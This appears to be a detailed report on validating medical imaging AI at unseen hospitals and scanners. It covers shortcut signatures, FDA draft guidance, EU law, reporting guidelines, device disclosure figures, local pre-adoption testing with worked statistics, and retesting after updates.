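| Chest X-rays, adversarial | 69% | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Chest X-rays, rebalanced | 67% | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Digits, ordinary | 80% | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Digits, rebalanced with a statistical penalty | 98% | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Adversarial training penalises a network if a second network can predict the shortcut from its features. On the X-rays, it left about as much information about sex in the features as rebalancing did, but the resulting model relied on sex far more. In the last row, line thickness could be predicted almost perfectly from the features, but reversing the link did no harm.

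Reducing the encoded information doesn't reliably help either. Another penalty, applied to the X-ray network without rebalancing, cut the probe's accuracy from 85% to 76%, but the reversed AUROC rose only from 0.46 to 0.49, well within the variation between training runs. Diagnostic performance therefore still needs to be tested directly, even when probe accuracy is low.

An encoded signature is still a risk, because a later user may train a diagnostic model on data in which the signature helps predict the diagnosis. De Jong and colleagues doubt that anyone can remove the signature cleanly afterwards, because hospitals also differ in their patients, and the features that identify the hospital probably overlap with those that indicate disease.

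Grisi and colleagues tested this risk. Probes identified the centre from all 20 models with at least 91% accuracy, so the presence of the signature hardly distinguished the models. They then trained simple tumour classifiers on each model's features, strengthening the link between centre and diagnosis in steps. Models with higher margins lost less performance as the link grew stronger. When the test patches came from the training centres, the rank correlation between margin and retained performance was 0.88 to 0.93 on three datasets, and the robustness index correlated with retained performance about as strongly. At centres absent from training, the correlation for the margin was 0.64 to 0.85, probably because a new centre brings other changes besides breaking the shortcut.

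## What regulators and reporting guidelines ask for

Developers choose to run most of the tests described so far. Regulators decide whether a company may sell an imaging model and can ask for results from new hospitals, but their published documents leave much of the test design to the company. Reporting guidelines cover what researchers should write about a test, not which test to run.

### The FDA's draft guidance

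The most specific document is the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft from January 2025. It describes what a company should send the agency when applying to sell an AI device in the United States. On hospitals and scanners, it recommends that:

- test data should in general come from different sites than the development data, and developers should have no access to them;
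- a company should generally not rely on a single site, and "at least three geographically diverse US clinical sites" or health care systems may be appropriate;
- the company should analyse performance by clinical site and by data collection equipment, as well as by patient characteristics such as age and sex.

The draft guidance isn't binding, and the final version won't be either. In FDA guidance, "should" means that something is suggested but not required, and a company can take another approach that satisfies the law. The wording about three sites is especially loose, because "may be appropriate" doesn't rule out a smaller test. Testing at three sites also leaves a very wide range of plausible results for the next hospital.

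New sites may still use the same types of scanner that produced the training images. The draft asks companies to show that their test data represent the equipment and imaging protocols of the intended use, but those scanners can meet that description.

The results for each site or scanner may be imprecise, because the draft recommends enough patients for a statistically sound result only when the company makes a specific claim about a subgroup. Otherwise, it recommends "reasonable numbers".

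Some products have a filter that rejects poor-quality images before the model analyses them. In the draft, the FDA also warns that the rejected images may be the difficult ones, a problem that a split by hospital can miss. It recommends a worst-case calculation that counts all the rejected images as errors. Suppose 100 patients with a disease are each scanned once on a new make of scanner. If the filter rejects 20 scans and the model detects the disease in 72 of the other 80, the company could report a sensitivity of 90%, but the worst case is 72%.

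Companies that test mainly abroad may need further data, even if their device performs well at ten unseen European hospitals. The draft asks them to explain how foreign patients and medical practice compare with those in the United States, and says that AI devices may need a higher proportion of American data than other devices.

### Status of the draft in December 2026

Two major trade associations argued early on that the FDA's draft guidance partly repeated existing guidance, according to the trade press article *Device makers wary of FDA guidance for AI-enabled software functions* (McCarty, 2025).

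The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put the final version on the B-list, for documents that the agency will publish if resources permit. In April 2026, the head of the FDA's device centre, Michelle Tarver, said the centre still planned to issue it, but MedTech Dive (2026) reported no date. Separately, Tarver told the audience to expect something on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) towards the end of the year.

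On 1 October, the FDA made the final version of the guidance one of its top priorities for the next 12 months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). No news of its publication had appeared by early December, so the three-site recommendation is still a draft.

The FDA can still demand better tests from individual companies. Many imaging models reach the American market through a procedure called 510(k), in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The agency can put a submission on hold until the company supplies more evidence.

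In April 2026, the FDA refused a petition from the company Harrison.ai to exempt several types of radiology software from 510(k) review under certain conditions, Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. The agency said that in one software category, it had put every submission it cleared over several years on hold first. The reasons always included weak performance testing or results, even though many of the companies already had a similar product on the market. Carey doesn't say how many of these problems concerned hospitals or scanners.

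### European law

European law is binding but much less specific about test sites. The Medical Device Regulation, which already applies to imaging AI sold in the European Union, requires clinical evidence that a device is safe and performs as intended under normal conditions of use. It also requires software to be reliable and produce repeatable results. It doesn't specify how many hospitals a test must include or require testing on unseen scanners.

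The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, adds requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example. AI medical devices that need an independent assessment under the Medical Device Regulation also fall into this class under the 2024 text. Two of the Act's articles matter most for testing:

- Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be relevant and sufficiently representative, and to take account of the geographical and other settings where people will use the system.
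- Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and requires the company to state the accuracy in the instructions for use.

A company that tested its model at one city hospital would struggle to show that its data represented hospitals across Europe. But neither article sets a minimum number of hospitals or a limit on how far performance may fall at a new one.

Lawmakers have also postponed these requirements. For high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices, they were due to apply from August 2027. The date is now 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. Parliament approved the change in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament press release, *AI Act*, 2026). The Council, which represents the member states, gave final approval later that month (EUbusiness,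 *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026).

One reason for the delay is that the technical standards aren't ready. A company that follows an official European standard can presume it meets the corresponding part of the Act, so a standard could turn "sufficiently representative" into a concrete test. According to the European Parliament, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and were still working on the rest.

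### International principles

The regulators of the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom published ten principles of Good Machine Learning Practice in 2021. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, which has a wider membership, issued its own version in January 2025.

One principle is that training and test data should be independent and developers should address every possible link between them, including links through patients, image acquisition and sites. This supports splitting data by hospital and scanner as well as by patient. However, the principles are voluntary and include no numbers.

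The FDA cites another principle, about the people who use the model, in recommending that companies measure how well a doctor and the model perform together. For software that helps doctors interpret images, the main evidence is usually a reader study, in which doctors read the same cases with and without the software. If the cases come from the training hospitals, the study may not show how well the software works elsewhere. Results may also differ at a new hospital because doctors who are new to a model may handle its mistakes less well than doctors who have used it for months.

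### What reporting guidelines require

Three reporting guidelines apply to most papers on medical imaging models. CLAIM is specific to imaging. TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, covers models that predict a diagnosis or an outcome from any kind of data. STARD-AI, from 2025, covers studies of how accurately an AI system diagnoses a condition.

CLAIM is the most useful of them for checking whether a model was tested on new hospitals and scanners. It asks authors to name their data sources, describe the image acquisition protocol, explain how they divided the data, and state the level at which the parts are separate, such as image, patient or institution. A reader can then tell whether the data were split by hospital or the same hospitals could appear in both the training and test sets.

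TRIPOD+AI asks for the number and location of the centres, and for any differences between the development and evaluation data. If authors examined how performance varied between hospitals, they should report that too. TRIPOD+AI has no item specifically about scanners because it covers all kinds of data.

STARD-AI builds on an older checklist that already covered where and when researchers found their patients. It adds items on how they collected and handled the data, and on bias and fairness.

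All three guidelines require reporting but not testing, so a study that trained and tested a model at one hospital, on one scanner, can follow them in full if it says so clearly. The FDA's draft recommends a particular kind of test, but it isn't binding. The AI Act will be binding but doesn't specify the test. A company could therefore comply with every document described here without testing its model on a make of scanner that wasn't in its training data.

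### What companies disclose

The FDA publishes a summary for most of the AI devices it authorises. In 2021, Wu and colleagues examined the summaries of 130 devices authorised from 2015 to 2020, many of them for imaging. Only 41 summaries gave the number of test sites. Four of those devices were tested at one site, eight at two and 29 at three or more, so a buyer could confirm testing at three or more sites for only 22% of the 130 devices. Some of the other devices may have been tested at many hospitals without the summary saying so, and even a summary that gave several sites didn't necessarily show that the training data came from elsewhere.

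A larger 2025 analysis by Windecker and colleagues found a clinical performance study in the public records of 505 of 903 AI devices (56%). Fewer than a third of these studies gave results by sex, and fewer than a quarter by age.

Lunde (2026) could link only 34 (2.5%) of the 1,357 AI devices the FDA had authorised by December 2025 to a registered prospective trial, which follows patients forward in time. Only three devices had been through a study of outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death, illness or readmission to hospital.

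These figures don't show how many devices were tested at an unseen hospital. A company can test a model on archived scans from 20 new hospitals without registering a trial, and such a test is often the best way to find scanners on which the model works poorly. A prospective trial at one hospital could show a benefit to patients there and still miss a failure elsewhere.

The FDA's draft would make the public summaries more informative. It recommends that companies describe the size and source of their datasets and explain how they kept the test data independent. It recommends reporting results by site and equipment in the labelling, which includes the user instructions, so a hospital may learn more from a product's labelling than from its public summary.

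### What foundation model studies test

Research papers on foundation models have a similar gap. In *Vision Foundation Models in Radiology*, Vergara-Richart, Rafael-Palou and colleagues (2026) reviewed 67 peer-reviewed studies that developed or adapted such models. The team works at Quibim, an imaging software company.

| | Studies, out of 67 |
|---|---|
| Used data from several centres | 56 |
| Explicitly tested performance across centres | 23 |
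| Explicitly tested performance across scanners | 4 |

Three studies appear in both of the last two rows, so 43 of the 67 did neither kind of test. A lack of suitable data wasn't always the obstacle. One brain MRI study used images from 14 scanners by five manufacturers, all at one institution, but isn't among the four studies that tested across scanners. One of those four also used 14 scanners at a single institution.

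Almost all the studies (97%) tested some form of generalisation. The most common form was generalisation to another disease (54 studies), followed by generalisation to another task, such as outlining organs instead of classifying images. Researchers can therefore correctly claim that their model generalises without having tested it at a new hospital.

The review may understate how much testing these models have had. It left out preprints, conference papers and studies that only compared existing models, so it would miss later tests of these models by independent teams at new hospitals.

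### The debate over a fixed requirement

A regulator could require every company to test at, say, three unseen hospitals and on two unseen makes of scanner. This would be easy to check but expensive, because each hospital adds a contract, a privacy review, technical work and experts to label the scans. In the FeTS challenge, setup alone took several weeks. Lunde lists the logistics of multi-centre trials among the barriers to rigorous evaluation. Small companies would probably struggle most with the cost, since they have fewer products to recover it from.

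A rule that requires a fixed number of cases from each hospital could be nearly impossible to meet for rare diseases. If a disease appears in one of every 1,000 scans, a hospital that does 20,000 relevant scans a year would see 20 cases a year and need five years to collect 100. If the rule required 100 cases at each of three hospitals, the company might have to use old scans from equipment the hospitals have since replaced.

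Delaying a product that works can also harm patients. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) argues that a poorly designed framework could delay access to useful tools and discourage investment. The Chamber, a business federation, wasn't addressing the three-site recommendation, but the argument applies to any test required before sale.

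Supporters of mandatory tests can answer that skipping a test leaves the risk with hospitals and their patients. The FDA made a related point when it refused a petition from Harrison.ai, which had argued that radiologists would readily notice software changes that affected safety. The agency replied that a doctor often can't tell a correct alarm from a false one on a screening mammogram without a biopsy. It also rejected the idea that an earlier clearance shows a company will develop and test its next product well.

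Companies can also reduce the cost of testing by using archived scans, sending the model to hospitals instead of collecting their data, or sharing a sequestered test set run by an independent organisation. For a rare disease, a regulator could accept a few cases from each of many hospitals and look mainly at the average result.

A company could avoid delay by first selling its model only for the makes of scanner it has tested, and adding others later. In the United States, it could propose the additions in a *predetermined change control plan*, which sets out future changes and how the company will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new submission for each one. According to Carey, the FDA suggested such plans to Harrison.ai as a way to achieve some of the petition's aims.

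Regulators could also accept less evidence before a product is sold in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. In August, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate generative AI devices. Crowell's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency is considering this approach for such devices.

Monitoring is a weak substitute for testing an imaging model on new scanners, because it can reveal a failure only after the model has analysed patients' scans, and only if someone establishes the correct diagnoses. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance says that a 510(k) submission generally doesn't need a monitoring plan, though the agency can require one for some types of device.

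The objections are strongest against requiring the same number of test sites for every product. Matching the requirement to what the developer claims about the product would avoid many of them, because a narrower claim needs a smaller test. A fixed number can also be too lenient, since three similar hospitals with the same scanner model would satisfy a three-site rule.

### What no document yet fixes

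The FDA's draft comes closest to a standard for testing on unseen hospitals and scanners, but it leaves most of the important details open.

| Part of the test | What the FDA's draft says | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | At least three in the US may be appropriate | A firm minimum, or one that rises with the breadth of the claim |
| Definition of a site | A clinical site or health care system | Whether hospitals that share scanners or radiologists count separately |
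| Scanners | Represent the intended use and analyse results by equipment | How many makes or models must be new to the model |
| Patients per site | Reasonable numbers | A minimum number, or a maximum width for the confidence interval |
| Pass mark | The company sets it in advance and justifies it clinically | The lowest acceptable result at the worst hospital |
| Pretraining | Name the dataset and explain how the company obtained the model | What to do if that dataset may include the test hospital |

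The European laws, the international principles and the reporting guidelines don't specify these details either. The final FDA guidance or the remaining European standards could specify some of them. But to choose a sensible number of sites, regulators need to know how much imaging models' performance varies between hospitals. They could estimate this if companies' submissions reported test results separately for each hospital, with confidence intervals.

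## Testing a model at one hospital before adoption

An authorised imaging model may never have run on images from the scanners at the hospital about to buy it. The hospital can look for gaps in the developer's evidence, then test the model on its own patients' images. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from a European imaging informatics society, advises hospitals to do this even for products with a CE mark, which allows sale in the European Union.

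### Reading the developer's evidence

The hospital should first list its own scanners, software versions and protocols, and ask the company which of them appeared in the test data. It should also ask how many test hospitals supplied no training data, how the model performed at each, and which threshold the company used. Public device summaries often omit these details.

*From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (Chamveha, Promwiset and colleagues, 2026) describes a Thai chest X-ray product with better evidence than most. The developers trained it at one Bangkok hospital, where its average AUROC was 0.994, and tested it on 5,992 X-rays from 13 hospitals across Thailand, where the average was 0.970. But the developers excluded portable X-rays from the development data, so a hospital that wants to use the model on its wards should ask whether the 13-hospital test included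 any. That test also had only 47 cases of collapsed lung, an average of fewer than four per hospital.

A model licensed for use with a scanner may still work poorly on it. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial product on 22,673 Swiss screening mammograms. The product was licensed for all three makes of machine in the study, Siemens, GE and Philips, but a company executive said its training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic. With the same threshold on every machine, it detected 90.5% of cancers on Siemens and GE machines and 65.7% (23 of 35) on Philips machines.

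A separate threshold for the Philips machines raised sensitivity to 77.1%, with a confidence interval of 60% to 90%. Even this may be too high, because Blum and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same cancers they used to measure sensitivity. They conclude that some hospitals may need a threshold for each device, or may have to avoid using the model on certain devices.

### The local test, step by step

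1. Collect consecutive past scans from every scanner on which the hospital will use the model, going back until there are enough patients with the disease. Taking every eligible scan prevents anyone from picking the clear cases.
2. Before running the model, write down the reference standard, the operating threshold and the rule for deciding whether to adopt it.
3. Run the model without showing its output to clinicians, including anyone who will set the reference answers.
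4. Count the detected cases, missed cases and false alarms for each scanner, along with any scans the software could not process.
5. Apply the rule.

The simplest reference standard is the radiologist's final report, but reports contain mistakes. *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm* (Tombach, Krompaß and colleagues, 2026) used 2,960 head CT scans from a German hospital to test software that detects bleeding in the skull. A radiologist re-read every scan where the software and the report disagreed, and found 12 bleeds that the reports had missed or left out. This method can't find a bleed that both the software and the report missed, so a hospital should also re-read a random sample of the scans where they agree.

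If the hospital wants to choose its own threshold, it needs a group of patients separate from those in the test, which can take a lot of data. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, the developer set the local threshold using 10,000 cases from each screening centre, and the researchers excluded those women from the test.

After the test on past scans, the hospital can run the model silently on new ones for a few weeks. This can reveal faults in the connection between the hospital's systems and the software. De Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, found that images from 4,992 women at a Scottish service never reached the AI because an old coding error ended the computer session after 30 minutes of inactivity. The AI rejected another 1,260 examinations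 that fell outside its intended use.

A silent run can also show that a threshold is out of date. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues set thresholds for Google's mammography model using scans from around 2016, then ran it silently at 12 London sites in 2023 and 2024 (*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, 2026). At the two services that ran these sites, the model would have recalled 11.3% and 12.3% of women for further tests, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader.

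The team's rule was that the AI's recall rate should be no more than two percentage points above the first reader's, and that the expected number of cases sent for a further opinion should stay below 2.5 times the usual number. After the team reset the thresholds at two weeks, the AI's recall rate fell to 6.7% at one service and 10.0% at the other. The first reader's rate was 4.7% at both, so the second service still missed the recall target.

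### What 100 diseased cases can show

Suppose a hospital's past scans include 100 patients with the disease, and the model detects 90 of them. The 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity is about 83% to 94%. If the hospital has four scanners and each scanned 25 of these patients, the results might look like this.

| Scanner | Detected | Sensitivity | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
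| 1 | 24 of 25 | 96% | 80% to 99% |
| 2 | 23 of 25 | 92% | 75% to 98% |
| 3 | 23 of 25 | 92% | 75% to 98% |
| 4 | 20 of 25 | 80% | 61% to 91% |
| **All** | **90 of 100** | **90%** | **83% to 94%** |

Scanner 4's result may reflect a real problem, or it may be due to chance. If the model's true sensitivity were 90% on all four scanners, its measured sensitivity would still be 80% or less on at least one of them about a third of the time.

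The hospital might have decided beforehand to adopt the model if the lower limit for all scanners together was at least 80% and the model detected at least 20 of the 25 cases on each scanner. This model meets both conditions. But if its true sensitivity on one scanner were only 75%, it would still detect at least 20 of the 25 cases there about 38% of the time. At a true sensitivity of 65%, it would do so about 8% of the time. The requirement for each scanner would therefore miss many moderate failures, although it would catch most severe ones. The adoption rule also needs a limit on false alarms, since a model that flagged every scan would meet both conditions.

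To get an interval as narrow as 83% to 94% for each scanner, the hospital would need about 400 diseased patients. If one scan in ten shows the disease, that means 4,000 consecutive scans. Screening needs far more scans. Kelly and colleagues estimate that measuring sensitivity to within five percentage points takes 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers per subgroup, or 10,000 to 15,000 examinations. Their own study found about eight such cancers per 1,000 women, and at that rate it would take nearly 19,000 examinations to find 150.

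A hospital that can't collect this many cases can let its rule include a third option besides adopting or rejecting the model, which is to keep testing. It could switch the model on for the other three scanners and keep running it silently on scanner 4 until that scanner has imaged 50 or 100 diseased patients.

### How commercial products have performed in hospitals

Software that detects bleeding in the skull on CT is among the most studied commercial imaging AI. The meta-analysis *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* reported a pooled sensitivity of 89.9% and specificity of 95.1% for commercial systems. Results at a single hospital can be quite different.

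Pedrini, Chrysostomou and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage*, tested a product from the company Aidoc at Geneva's university hospital. They ran it on consecutive emergency head scans for three months and sent its results to a separate archive that the radiologists couldn't see. Of the 2,153 scans, 331 showed bleeding.

| | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Specificity (95% interval) |
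|---|---|---|
| Software | 84.0% (79.7–87.5) | 94.4% (93.2–95.4) |
| Trainee radiologists | 96.4% (93.8–97.9) | 99.6% (99.1–99.8) |

The comparison may favour the trainees because the reference standard was the final report of a senior radiologist who had checked the trainee's report but not seen the software's results. The software flagged six of the 12 bleeds that the trainees missed, but it also raised 101 false alarms, about 17 for each of those six.

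Pedrini and colleagues list five earlier studies of the same company's software, with sensitivities of 68%, 73%, 82%, 87% and 92%. Differences in patients could explain some of this range. In Geneva, the software detected 95.2% of cases with bleeding in several places but only 69.2% of those with bleeding in one place. These single-site bleeds made up 43% of the Geneva cases. If they made up 75% at another hospital and the detection rate for each type stayed the same, sensitivity there would be about 76%. Both Geneva scanners were Siemens models, so the study provides no evidence about other makes.

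Accurate detection may not improve care. *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* describes a study by Savage and colleagues in which bleeding-detection software improved neither detection nor reporting time for scans. In another study, by Bark and colleagues, timely detection didn't lead to faster escalation of treatment. A silent test can't measure these effects because nobody acts on the software's output.

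In a more favourable example from breast screening, de Vries and colleagues used a commercial model live at the Scottish service as an extra check on 10,889 women, with thresholds set using the service's own past scans. The model flagged 1,345 women whom two human readers had not recalled. After another look, the readers recalled 55 of them and found 11 cancers in addition to the 106 found by routine screening.

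### Should local tests replace external validation?

*External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* (Youssef, Pencina and colleagues, 2023) argues that every hospital should test a model before using it and keep testing it afterwards. Researchers often choose external datasets because they are available, not because they resemble data from the hospitals that will use the model. Hospitals also differ in how staff respond to a model's output, so an external test can't show whether the model will be useful at a particular hospital. Youssef and colleagues propose first testing the model on past data, then running it without showing staff its output and fine-tuning it on the data collected.

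Their argument is strongest for models that use information about how a hospital operates. They point out that if a model that predicts readmissions worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, one would have to ask how that was possible. An imaging model is more likely to work in all three places because a tumour is the same disease everywhere, though scanners and protocols still differ.

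Van Calster and colleagues argue that no prediction model is ever simply "validated". Patients vary between places, measurements vary, and both change over time, so one external validation is only a snapshot. Their example is EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths after heart surgery. Between 2001 and 2011, the actual death rate in Britain and Ireland fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, while the average predicted rate rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. The model's AUROC showed no steady decline, so a hospital that checked only AUROC would have missed that the model increasingly overestimated risk.

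Van Calster and colleagues still call for more external validation, across many places, followed by a local study before a hospital uses the model.

There are practical reasons not to rely on local tests alone. A local test comes late, when a hospital has already chosen a product and may have paid for it. If hospitals rely only on their own tests, each may have to discover the same scanner problem separately. The tests are also small, as in the four-scanner example, and many hospitals lack the staff to run them. Even at the Scottish service, which had a research team, time and governance constraints ruled out recalibrating the model before the live study, which the company had recommended.

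External results also make a small local test easier to interpret. If a model had detected about 90% of cases at 20 other hospitals with the same type of scanner as scanner 4, detecting only 20 of 25 on scanner 4 would probably be bad luck. If its results elsewhere had ranged from 68% to 92%, as with the bleeding-detection software, the same local result would be more worrying. External testing is therefore worth keeping, although Youssef and colleagues are right that it can't take the place of a local test.

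A hospital that fine-tunes a model needs to test the tuned version on patients whose data were not used for tuning. *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* recommends local calibration only where the product supports it and the law permits it.

Hospitals can share some of the work. The same paper describes the American College of Radiology's AI-LAB, a service for evaluating models on a hospital's own data, and Assess-AI, a service for monitoring them in use. In August 2026, twelve American health systems formed a consortium with Aidoc and said they would share evidence and lessons about governance, according to Imaging Technology News' *Healthcare Systems, Aidoc Create Diagnostic AI Consortium* (2026). Sharing results by scanner would be especially useful to smaller hospitals, though the consortium is not an independent tester because it includes Aidoc, the seller.

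### When to repeat the test

A hospital should repeat the test whenever the images, the model or the patients change. The kind of change determines which scans it needs.

| Change | Scans for the new test |
|---|---|
| New version of the AI model | The hospital's saved test set, run through both versions |
| New scanner, or new software on an old one | New scans from that machine |
| New protocol, such as a sharper CT kernel | New scans under that protocol, or old raw data processed again |
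| New group of patients, such as after a merger | Consecutive scans from those patients |
| No known change for a year | Recent consecutive scans from every scanner |

In an earlier test of a commercial model on the Scottish service's past scans, the model's monthly recall rate would have been 8% to 13% before a software upgrade to the mammography machines and 24% to 39% afterwards. The AI model hadn't changed, and the human readers' recall rate stayed about the same. For the later live study, de Vries and colleagues paused all changes to the machines.

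A new machine can also change a model's recall rate, even if it comes from the same manufacturer. In Kelly and colleagues' study of past scans, Google's model recalled 6.3% of women scanned on an older Hologic machine and 10.9% of those scanned on a newer one.

An update to the AI can improve one measure of performance and worsen another, so a hospital would want to know about both changes before installing it. Tombach and colleagues ran two prototype versions of the Siemens bleeding-detection software on the same 996 scans. The newer version detected 91 of the 103 bleeds, up from 80, but its false alarms doubled from 22 to 44.

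Updates can also change which patients a model flags. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, compared two versions of a commercial mammography model on 117,709 Norwegian examinations. The newer version gave the highest risk score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, up from 87.1%. It raised 58 cancers to the highest score and dropped 11 below it.

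Barati, Duan and colleagues, in *Clinical evaluation and regression test of a commercial deep‐learning auto‐segmentation model*, recommend that hospitals keep their own benchmark dataset for checks of this kind. The hospital should not share it with the model's vendor, as with any sequestered test set. A saved dataset can't test how the model performs on a new scanner, because all its images come from earlier scanners.

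Between tests, the hospital can track the share of scans that the model flags on each scanner without needing any diagnoses. This would have revealed the Scottish upgrade, but it can miss a loss of sensitivity. Suppose a hospital does 500 scans a week, 50 of them showing the disease, and the model has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. It would flag about 68 scans in an average week, and that number would usually vary between about 53 and 82 by chance. If sensitivity fell to 80%, the model would miss five more patients a week, but the average number of flagged scans would only fall to about 63, which is well within the normal range.
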